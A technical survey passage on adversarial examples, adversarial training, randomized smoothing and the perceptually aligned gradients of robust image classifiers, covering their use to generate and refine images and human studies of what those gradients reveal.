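# Adversarially robust scorers and perceptually aligned gradients as guidance signals

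## Why does raising an ordinary classifier's score produce noise instead of a picture?

A scorer is a learned function that takes an input and returns a number that someone wants to raise. An image classifier is a scorer because, for each class, such as "fox" or "baseball", it returns the log-probability that a picture belongs to that class. A reward model, which developers train on human judgements to rate a language model's answers, is also a scorer. Engineers build scorers to grade inputs, but they can also use them to make inputs by starting from some picture, changing it slightly so that the score rises, and repeating. This would produce a picture of a fox if a high "fox" score always meant that the picture looked like a fox.

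Training a neural network involves computing how its error would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation can be applied to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. It then gives the input gradient, which has one number per pixel for how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. Gradient ascent on the input slightly brightens pixels with positive numbers and darkens those with negative numbers, then computes the gradient for the new picture and repeats.

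Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1000 labelled classes. Starting from a blank image, they searched for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the classifier's raw score for class c and the second term penalizes large pixel values. They avoided the final probability because it can also rise when the scores of all the other classes fall. The results contained some recognizable parts of objects, such as dog faces and fox ears, so the gradients of an ordinary classifier do carry some information about what things look like. But the penalty was helping.

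### What the optimized pictures look like

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated the experiment, focusing on the classifier's confidence. They started with the average ImageNet picture plus a little random noise and used gradient ascent until the network gave the target class a probability of 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Stronger regularization made them easier to recognize but slightly lowered the classifier's confidence.

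Starting from a photograph does not rescue the procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, let the search move up to 40 units away from a source photograph, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 and distance measured as the ordinary Euclidean length of the list of changes. Over a colour image 224 pixels square, that comes to about a tenth of the full brightness range per value. An ordinary network's score climbed, and the photograph turned grainy. (Robust classifiers given the same allowance produced features of the target class, which is the phenomenon that the next section takes up.)

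With a much smaller limit on how much the image can change, it does not even turn grainy. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change, found by maximizing the network's error, could make it misclassify an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model's output changes greatly is called an adversarial example. According to *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025), researchers came upon adversarial attacks while trying to turn a network's internal representations back into pictures. The paper also reports that large models still suffer from adversarial examples and that no solution has emerged at scale.

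### A linear scorer with 150,528 inputs

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how a change that nobody sees can move the score so far.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that a scorer multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Digital images usually store each value in 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is 1/255. Now raise every value that has a positive weight by one level, and lower every value that has a negative weight by one level. Each value adds 0.01 × 1/255 to the score, and together they add

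150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

A one-level difference in pixel values is invisible to people, but if the score is a log-odds, a rise of 5.9 takes the probability of the class from 5% to about 95%.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down a level, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail against a search that follows its gradient. In general, with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a change of at most ε per input, the score can rise by εmn, so the possible rise grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed.

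The same sum shows why gradient ascent doesn't produce a picture. Suppose a visible edit, painting a fox's ear, changes 10,000 values by 50 levels each, and the direction of the change matches the sign of the weight in 52% of them. The score then rises by only 0.8, although the edit is about thirteen times as long, in Euclidean terms, as the invisible one. Gradient ascent follows the direction that raises the score most for a given length of change, which here is a fine speckle matched to the weights.

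Goodfellow and colleagues found this effect in a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered along the signs of its weights. The pattern added to the digits had no readily recognizable connection to 3s or 7s. A single step of the same kind also fooled deep networks, and the researchers took this as evidence that deep networks behave too linearly.

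The linear example shows how many tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain deep networks. Modern image networks are built from many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version do not lie on the same piece. It also found more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The speckle can also contain recognizable shapes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the perturbations many different networks produced for one image tended to cancel the parts peculiar to each network and reveal such shapes, in one case a frog's.

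Nguyen and colleagues proposed a different explanation as their leading hypothesis. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image. Training makes it divide the space of possible images into one region per class, and the region for "fox" can be vastly larger than the small part of it that photographs of foxes occupy. A search can go deep into the region, where confidence is high, without coming near a photograph. The classifier doesn't model p(x), the probability of such an image occurring at all. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) restates a proof of a related gap in the training objective: one can alter a classifier's input gradients arbitrarily without changing its training loss or accuracy, so good accuracy is not evidence of good gradients.

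### Repairing the scorer

One obvious fix is to train the network on the images that fool it. Nguyen and colleagues collected unrecognizable images that had fooled a digit classifier, labelled them as a new class, retrained the network and searched for more. After fifteen rounds, the search still found unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. The method worked better on ImageNet, where retraining lowered the median confidence the search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to recognize the image generator's style, which would not help against a different kind of search.

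Adversarial training applies the idea at every training step. It starts with a threat model, which is the set S of changes the network must withstand. S usually contains all changes whose size in a given norm is below a limit called the radius. The L∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length. The invisible change in the linear example has an L∞ size of 1/255 and an L2 size of about 1.5.

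Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change δ to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average over the training data.

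The inner problem has many local maxima and is hard to solve exactly, especially for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L∞ threat model the loop runs like this:

1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the allowed radius of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
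4. If the result lies outside the allowed set, move it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Return to step 2.

Despite its name, the projected gradient descent loop increases the loss. When applied to the score of a chosen class, it performs gradient ascent on the input while keeping the input within a set distance of its starting point. Kaur and colleagues used it this way to make their images.

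The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at very similar loss values. This persuaded them that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though the evidence is experimental and does not prove it.

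Adding random noise to training images is a poor substitute for searching for the perturbations that most mislead the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on randomly perturbed images as a control, and one-step attacks still fooled them 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on such attacks.

Randomized smoothing uses noise differently. It replaces a scorer f by its average over noisy copies of the input,

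f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ], with ε drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

In practice one estimates the average from a finite number of samples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied the version that returns the class which f most often assigns to the noisy copies, and proved a guarantee for it. If the top class comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an L2 size below

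R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The noise itself is enormous by comparison: over 150,528 values its typical length is about 194. It drowns out the small, carefully aligned changes that an attack relies on.

The guarantee holds for any f, but obtaining it lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify 49% of predictions as correct and stable at radius 0.5, with a classifier that was right on 67% of clean images. At radius 3, they could certify 12%, with a classifier that was right on 44% of clean images. Smoothing and adversarial training both aim to produce a robust scorer, one whose output barely changes under small worst-case changes to the input, and neither is designed to make the gradients look like anything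 recognizable.

### Constraining the search

The alternative is to leave the scorer unchanged and use a generative prior, a model of what real data look like, to keep the search near plausible inputs. The prior supplies the missing p(x), so a speckled image's low plausibility offsets its high score. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this in 2014, but added that the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet. Generative models now do, largely because of diffusion models.

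A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to give x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where α_t falls from 1 to 0 as the step number t rises, so only noise is left at the last step. A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step and usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed that, once the noising process is fixed, its reversal depends on a single unknown quantity, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, ∇ log p_t(x). This gradient, called the data score, points from a noisy image towards more probable ones and is unrelated to the number that a scorer returns.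 Classifier guidance adds a classifier's input gradient to the data score at each step.

### Measuring the results

Anyone who compares such methods needs to grade thousands of generated images, and the usual grades come from another neural network, the Inception classifier. The Inception Score, which *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced, is

exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

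where p(y|x) holds Inception's class probabilities for one generated image, p(y) is their average over all the generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The score is high when Inception labels each image confidently and the labels vary across the set. It never compares the images with real ones.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares generated images with real ones. It fits a Gaussian to Inception's internal features for each set, using their mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower distance is better. Poor images and good images of too few kinds can both raise the FID, so researchers also report precision and recall to distinguish these problems. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within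 the range of the real data, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated data. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the commonly used version of these two measures.

The Inception Score and FID have a weakness here because both depend on an ordinary classifier. Kawar and colleagues relay the suspicion that repeatedly following one classifier's gradient amounts to an attack on the Inception classifier, which would improve the scores without improving the pictures. Human ratings therefore deserve some weight wherever a study collected them.

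The search can be constrained without a learned prior. Fort and Whitaker obtained coherent pictures from ordinary CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a text. They built each image as a sum of layers from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels and optimized all the layers together, with random shifts and added noise. Without these measures, the same models produced adversarial patterns. So the noise comes partly from the scorer and partly from the freedom of the search, and one could repair the scorer, constrain the search, or do both.

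## What do the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers show?

In 2018 a group at MIT displayed the gradients of adversarially trained networks and found that, unlike those of ordinary networks, they were legible.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displayed it as an image. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad animal categories such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes, whereas earlier work had needed extra techniques to make an ordinary network's gradients legible.

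They then followed the gradients from a test image, using PGD to raise the loss over a much greater distance than the training had covered. On Restricted ImageNet, for example, they had trained one network to withstand changes with an L2 size of 1, and they let the search go to 40. The image became a noisy version of itself with an ordinary network, but with a robust network it acquired features of another class and could often pass for a member of that class. A simple pixel-by-pixel blend between the original and the result gave a plausible gradual transition from one animal to the other. These findings rest on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures, and they called the experiments exploratory.

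The paper mainly studied how adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Its mathematical model of that drop also gives a simple picture of what happens to the gradient. Each example in the model has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them is nearly useless, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse that average and push its accuracy below 1%. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

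Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier in this model that is right on 99% of clean examples is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so the accurate classifier's gradient is spread thinly over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on one. Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s behaved similarly. The ordinary one gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored them.

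### Working backwards from a representation

The last layer of a classifier computes the class scores from a list of numbers, the activations of the layer before it. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, called this list the representation R(x) of an image x and tried to recover images from it. They took a starting image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for the change δ that minimizes

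‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂.

The search ran for 10,000 steps with a distance limit of 1000. The limit had no effect, because two 224 × 224 pixel pictures with values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 388 apart.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the search found images whose representation nearly matched the target's but which still looked like the starting image. With a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at radius 3, the image came to resemble the target. This happened from different starting photographs and from pure noise, and also for targets from classes the network had never seen in training. When the researchers kept the search close to the starting image, they could still match the target's representation in the ordinary network, but in the robust network they had to allow changes far larger than 3. Adversarial training had therefore affected the network's behaviour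 well beyond the radius used in training.

They also changed images to raise a single entry of the representation rather than match all of them. In the ordinary network, this produced patterns with no discernible meaning. In the robust network, raising a given entry added the same recognizable visual feature, such as stripes, to any starting image. The test photographs with the highest values for that entry showed the same feature. Stopping the process early could add stripes to a photograph and leave the rest mostly intact.

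None of these searches used a regularizer, so everything in the pictures beyond the starting image comes from the network. Earlier methods had obtained attractive pictures from ordinary networks by blurring, shifting or otherwise constraining the image during the search, which makes it hard to tell how much of each picture comes from the network and how much from the constraint.

On the full ImageNet, the robust network classified 57.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Under attacks of size 3, the robust network was right on 35.2% of images and the ordinary one on 0.1%.

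### One classifier as an image generator

In the same month the group turned the effect into a tool. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images of a class y as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian to the training images of class y, using their mean and covariance. (For large images they did this at a quarter of the resolution.)
2. Draw a starting image x₀ from this Gaussian and enlarge it if necessary.
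3. Within an L2 distance ε of x₀, take 60 PGD steps that lower the loss L(x, y), which raises the log-probability of class y.

For ImageNet, the step size was 1 and ε was 40, though the classifier had trained only against changes of size 3. For CIFAR-10, the step size was 0.5 and ε was 30. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3072 values, so a distance of 30 amounts to more than half the full brightness range per value, enough to replace most of the picture. The results vary only because of the random draw in the second step, since the search always turns the same starting image into the same result.

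The samples were varied and many were recognizable, even though the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. But the method still includes a crude generative prior. An image drawn from a Gaussian fitted to photographs of one class already has some of their typical colours and layout.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their samples with those of generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator trains against a second network that is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's samples had a better Inception Score than those of BigGAN, the strongest GAN in 2019, at 259 against 233, though the resolutions differed slightly (224 pixels for the classifier and 256 for BigGAN). Their FID, for which lower is better, was much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4.

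The Inception Score especially favors this method because it is computed from a classifier's confidence, and the method works by raising a classifier's confidence. Suppose a generator has memorized one picture for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes, and Inception's prediction p(y|x) for each picture puts all its weight on that picture's class. Then p(y) is 1/1000 for each class, the divergence between p(y|x) and p(y) is log 1000, and the score is exp(log 1000) = 1000. Real ImageNet photographs score only 332, because Inception classifies many of them with less confidence. A set of pictures can therefore outscore real photographs by being easier to classify, even if the pictures don't vary within a class or look natural.

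Santurkar and colleagues gave this explanation themselves, noting that their samples are in effect adversarial examples and so are likely to get confident predictions from Inception too. They did not test the explanation separately. The advantage did not hold on CIFAR-10, where their Inception Score was 7.5, compared with 9.2 for BigGAN and 8.4 for an older GAN.

The same classifier also edited existing pictures. To fill in a missing patch, the researchers minimized

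L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂,

where x is the damaged picture and the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The second term penalizes changes outside the patch. Many of the repairs looked like the original. Some were plausible but different, and others were plainly wrong.

For super-resolution, they enlarged a small picture, then adjusted it to raise the score of its class while keeping it close to the enlargement. On Restricted ImageNet pictures shrunk eightfold, this gave a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy) of 21.53 decibels, compared with 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging pictures. That is only about 5% less squared error, but the pictures looked much sharper in the parts that mattered for the class.

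The researchers also turned pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, both with the ImageNet classifier and with a robust classifier trained on only those two classes. However, a two-class classifier trained against L∞ changes seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so raising its "horse" score on a picture of a zebra did not produce a believable horse. The gradient of a robust classifier points towards whatever visible evidence the classifier uses, which may not be the object that the label names.

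### Smoothed classifiers

All these results came from adversarial training, so the effect might have been specific to that procedure. Kaur and colleagues repeated the main experiments with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over noisy copies of the input. They used a ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples, on ImageNet pictures with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 added to every pixel value.

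At each step they estimated the smoothed classifier's gradient by averaging the gradients of the class score on 20 noisy copies of the current image, then moved the image in that direction. Within a distance of 40, the images took on features of the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network. The images often lacked global coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

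With a noise level of σ = 1, the search tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while with σ = 0.25 it tended to scatter parts of one across the picture. More noise makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, so this is some evidence that the pictures improve with robustness itself. The researchers again judged the pictures by eye.

### Touching up the output of a generator

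When generation starts from a blurry random draw, the classifier has to supply nearly all the structure of the picture. Ganz and Elad (2021) thought the images that a robust classifier made alone were disappointing, so in *BIGRoC* they started from the finished output of an existing generator and used a few PGD steps to raise the score of the class that the image was supposed to show. If the generator had no class labels, they used the robust classifier's predicted class as the target.

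If the limit on the change is too small, the picture stays almost the same, and if it is too large, the search overwrites the picture. The result also depends on the norm used to measure the change. An L∞ limit, which lets every pixel change by up to the same amount, produced unnatural pictures whose structure had changed entirely. An L2 limit, which allows larger changes in a few places, preserved most of the content.

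One robust classifier per dataset improved the FID of every generator they tried. The table gives a selection.

| Generator | Images | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (an older type of generator) | CIFAR-10 | 152.04 | 88.68 |
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 7.45 | 6.79 |
| BigGAN with improved training | CIFAR-10 | 4.37 | 3.95 |
| Diffusion model with classifier guidance | ImageNet, 128 pixels | 2.97 | 2.53 |
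| Diffusion model with classifier guidance | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 3.94 | 3.63 |

The gains are smaller for better generators, but they persist even for a diffusion model that had already used a classifier during generation. To check whether robustness was responsible, Ganz and Elad ran the same procedure on the 128-pixel diffusion images with other classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-50 worsened the FID from 2.97 to 3.19. The diffusion model's own guiding classifier improved it to 2.77, and the robust classifier improved it to 2.53.

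A similar test on CIFAR-10 gave a less clear result. Refining a GAN's output with an ordinary classifier lowered its FID from 22.32 to 19.71, while the most robust classifier lowered it to 15.87. About 40% of the improvement therefore didn't require robustness. Part of it may be an artefact, because FID depends on an ordinary classifier's internal features.

Ganz and Elad took 100 images from the 128-pixel diffusion model and showed people each original beside its refined version, asking which looked better. Across 1038 answers, people chose the refined image 56% of the time and the original 19% of the time, and otherwise called the two the same. The refined version won the majority vote in 83 of the 100 pairs. This is better evidence than a lower FID, but the refined images also had sharper edges and higher contrast, which people may like in any picture. A comparison with an ordinary sharpening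 filter would have shown whether people preferred the refined images for more than that.

### Three effects under one name

Researchers speak of "perceptually aligned gradients" for at least three effects, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The first pictures from Tsipras and colleagues each show a single gradient, computed at a real photograph, which reveals the pixels the loss is sensitive to. If these pixels trace the outline of a dog, the network responds to the dog rather than to speckle. But even when the gradient at the starting photograph is legible, the image can turn into nonsense after fifty gradient steps, because the steps soon make it unlike real photographs.

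In image synthesis, the search computes a new gradient at every step, usually at pictures unlike anything in the training data, and the changes have to add up to something recognizable. A scorer is useful for guidance when its gradients have this property. Kaur and colleagues called such gradients "perceptually aligned", and the rest of this account uses the term in the same sense.

Averaged saliency maps are a separate matter. A saliency map is a display of how strongly each pixel affects a class score. For an ordinary network it tends to be speckled, but it becomes sharper if one adds noise to the photograph many times and averages the gradients, a technique known as SmoothGrad. The connection to smoothing is exact. For a scorer f that one smooths with Gaussian noise ε,

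∇f_σ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + ε) ],

so the averaged map of f is the gradient of the smoothed scorer f_σ. Still, a sharper map only makes it easier to see where a network is sensitive. It doesn't establish that following the averaged gradient of an ordinary network would draw the object, and the network that Kaur and colleagues used had trained on noisy pictures.

### Do people see what the network responds to?

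Nearly all the judgements so far came from researchers who knew the target class. A fairer test is to show the pictures to people who don't know it and measure what they report.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran such a test with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They altered photographs from the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet by following the gradients of a ResNet-50. In one condition, the change only had to drive the network's classification away from the correct category. In another, the change had to make the network choose a specific wrong category, and they did this to each photograph eight times, once for each wrong category. A rater saw one picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among the nine categories.

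The researchers compared an ordinary network with three trained against L2 changes of size 1, 3 and 10. They altered images by at most 30 because they estimated that random changes up to that size don't affect what people see in an image. A change of 30 is still visible. Spread over 150,528 values, it comes to about 8% of the brightness range per value, but it is well below the typical distance between two photographs.

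Image changes computed from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With the network trained at radius 3, changes of size 30 led raters to choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular category, raters chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

As a control, the researchers moved each photograph the same distance towards a random photograph of the target category instead of following a gradient. This had no measurable effect on what people reported, so neither the size of the change nor the presence of pixels from real dog photographs explains the result. Changes of the same size based on the robust network's gradients were far more effective at making people report a dog.

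Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that the effect does not depend on a brief glance. The method also worked on other starting pictures. People chose the target category 51% of the time for pictures of the same animals from other sources and 55% of the time for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. More robustness did not always help, since changes made with the network trained at radius 10 had to be larger than those made with the network trained at radius 3 to disrupt people's answers to the same degree. People were also less sensitive to the changes than a second robust network was, and the changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt their answers as often.

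Starting from random noise gave the highest success rate, 70%, but for some target categories the resulting pictures were often unconvincing. The success rate doesn't measure how natural a picture looks, because a rater who must pick one of nine animals will pick "frog" for a green smear with two dark spots if nothing else on the list fits better. Gaziv and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that robust gradients point towards what people use to tell categories apart, but much weaker evidence that following them produces natural pictures.

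### What the network ignores

A gradient shows what a network is sensitive to. A network is also insensitive to many differences between images, and these could include differences that people consider essential, even if the changes it does respond to also matter to people.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen layer of a network. To make one, the researchers started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched. They kept the metamer only if its activations were far closer to the natural input's than those of two random natural inputs are to each other, and if the network gave the metamer and its natural input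 the same label. The two inputs therefore also produce nearly the same activations in every later layer. If people were insensitive to the same differences as the network, they would recognize the metamer too.

In two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants, people sorted metamers of ten ordinary vision networks into 16 categories. They easily recognized metamers from early layers, but recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance for the last layers, even though the networks still classified those pictures correctly. Many of the pictures from the last layers looked like noise. The pattern was the same for sound metamers of two networks that recognize spoken words.

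Feather and colleagues also tested changes to architecture and training, including some meant to improve robustness. Some changes made the metamers easier for people to recognize, but in every model tested, metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognize than natural images or sounds. Some of the changes that helped people recognize metamers did not improve scores on robustness tests. Whether other networks recognized a model's metamers predicted human recognition better than robustness did. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't, even though its task doesn't require it to.

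Making a metamer of the second-to-last layer is almost the same procedure as Engstrom and colleagues' inversion, but the two papers differ strikingly in tone. Engstrom and colleagues showed each recovered image beside its target and concluded that the two were similar. Participants in the metamer study had to name the image's category without seeing the target. An image made with a robust network can be much closer to the target than one made with an ordinary network and still be hard to name.

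Blind human judgements in the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues therefore support calling the direction of a robust network's gradient "perceptual". The word does not describe everything the network accepts, because robust networks still accept some noise-like images. Someone who uses the network to make images needs both the gradient direction and the accepted images to be perceptual, because a long enough search can exploit whatever the scorer is insensitive to.

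### Classifying and modelling at once

If training a network to classify leaves out something that people use, the network might acquire it by learning what images look like. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the training objective while keeping the architecture and data fixed. The networks did not differ in adversarial training, so the results are only indirect evidence about robust classifiers. Each network could both assign a label, p(y|x), and estimate how probable an image is, p(x). A coefficient α set the balance between the two, from pure classification at α = 0 to pure image modelling at α = 1.

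They trained networks at eleven values of α and compared them with people on six benchmarks:

- which of two distorted patches looks more like the original
- how glossy a surface looks
- how people's labels divide on ambiguous pictures
- which distorted pictures people misclassify
- whether shape or texture decides the label when the two conflict
- which regions of a picture people mark as useful for recognizing the object

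On every benchmark, the network that matched people most closely had an intermediate α. The best α was about 0.3 for the regions people mark, about 0.8 for their disagreements over ambiguous pictures, and around 0.5 or 0.6 for most other benchmarks.

A network with α = 1 was never trained to categorize, so it was unlikely to win where the benchmark needs a label. Pure classification (α = 0) never won either, which is more informative. At α = 0, maps of the regions that influenced the network's answer were diffuse and fragmented, while at α = 0.3 they gathered around the parts of the object that people had marked. The networks also relied more on shape as α rose. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the best mixed networks classified it by shape about 70% of the time, well above ordinary classifiers such as ResNet-50 but below people, who do so about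 96% of the time.

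## Why does adversarial training change the gradients?

Adversarial training only penalizes a network for changing its answer when an image changes slightly. A linear classifier is the easiest place to see why this penalty leads to gradients that add features such as fox ears to an image, because the worst attack on it has an exact formula.

### A coordinate that is always zero

Take a linear classifier with weights w, which labels an input x by the sign of w·x, and let the correct label y be +1 or −1. The logistic loss, the usual training loss for two classes, is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). It is small when the margin y w·x is large and positive. An attacker who may add any change with an L2 size up to ε does most damage by moving straight against the weights, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖. The adversarial loss is therefore

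log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖)).

Now suppose each input has two coordinates. The first is 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones. The second is 0 in every training example, like a corner pixel that is black in every handwritten digit. The second weight always multiplies zero, so it does not affect the ordinary loss, and gradient descent leaves it at its initial value, such as 3.

Suppose the weights are (1, 3). The margin is 2 on every example and the loss is 0.13, so no problem is visible on the training data. But the input gradient of w·x is w. Following it to raise the score moves the input three units along the empty coordinate for every unit along the informative one, and 90% of the gradient's squared length points away from the data.

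An attack of size 1 lowers the margin by √10 ≈ 3.16, making it negative and raising the loss to 1.43. With the second weight at 0, the same attack lowers the margin only from 2 to 1, and the loss is 0.31. A weight on a coordinate that is zero in every example lengthens w without improving any prediction, so the adversarial loss is always lower without it. Adversarial training drives this weight to zero, and the gradient then lies along the data. It does the same to the component of w in any direction at right angles to all the training examples.

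Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, has the same effect on a linear model. In a linear model the weights are the input gradient, so penalizing one penalizes the other. Engineers routinely use weight decay on ordinary deep networks too, but those networks still have noisy gradients. A deep network's gradient depends on the product of many layers' weights and varies from image to image, so small weights don't guarantee a small gradient. Adversarial training directly penalizes the network's response to changed inputs.

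### When weak features become harmful

Real images vary at least slightly in most directions, and many of these directions are weakly related to the label. The toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues models this case with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each equal to noise plus 0.03 times the label.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε can lower the margin by ε per unit of weight. A unit of weight on a weak feature therefore adds 0.03 − ε to the average worst-case margin. A unit on the strong feature adds 0.9 − ε, because that feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and disagrees 5%. Once ε exceeds 0.03, any weight on a weak feature lowers the average margin and adds noise, so the adversarial loss is lowest when that weight is zero.

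The weak features lose their advantage earlier than that. Under attack, the sign of their average is correct with probability Φ(3 − 100ε), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

| Allowed shift ε | Accuracy of the weak features' average | Accuracy of the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
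| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

The two are equally accurate at ε ≈ 0.014. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar on handwritten digits. They obtained a robust linear classifier without adversarial training by training it normally on only the pixels that were fairly well correlated with the label. As they added more pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

But the toy result depends heavily on the norm. An L2 attacker has a fixed length to spread over all the features, and shifting every weak feature by 0.03 takes a length of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. A length just over 1 is enough to reverse the strong feature every time, and under an attack of that length the weak features' average is still right about 97.7% of the time. L2 adversarial training would therefore keep the weak features, and many of the most recognizable pictures came from networks trained against L2 changes. The toy distribution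 shows how robust training can discard predictive features, but it doesn't establish which features an image classifier discards.

It also doesn't explain why people should be able to see the surviving feature. Tsipras and colleagues argue that invariance to changes within the training radius makes a network more like human vision, because people presumably don't notice those changes either. This is plausible for what the network ignores, but it doesn't follow that the network remains sensitive to the same things people are.

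### On and off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues applied the idea of an empty direction to images. Photographs lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. At a photograph x, the directions along this surface form a flat space called the tangent space, and a matrix P projects any change onto it. Slightly turning a fox's head is a nearly on-manifold change, while adding speckle is mostly off-manifold.

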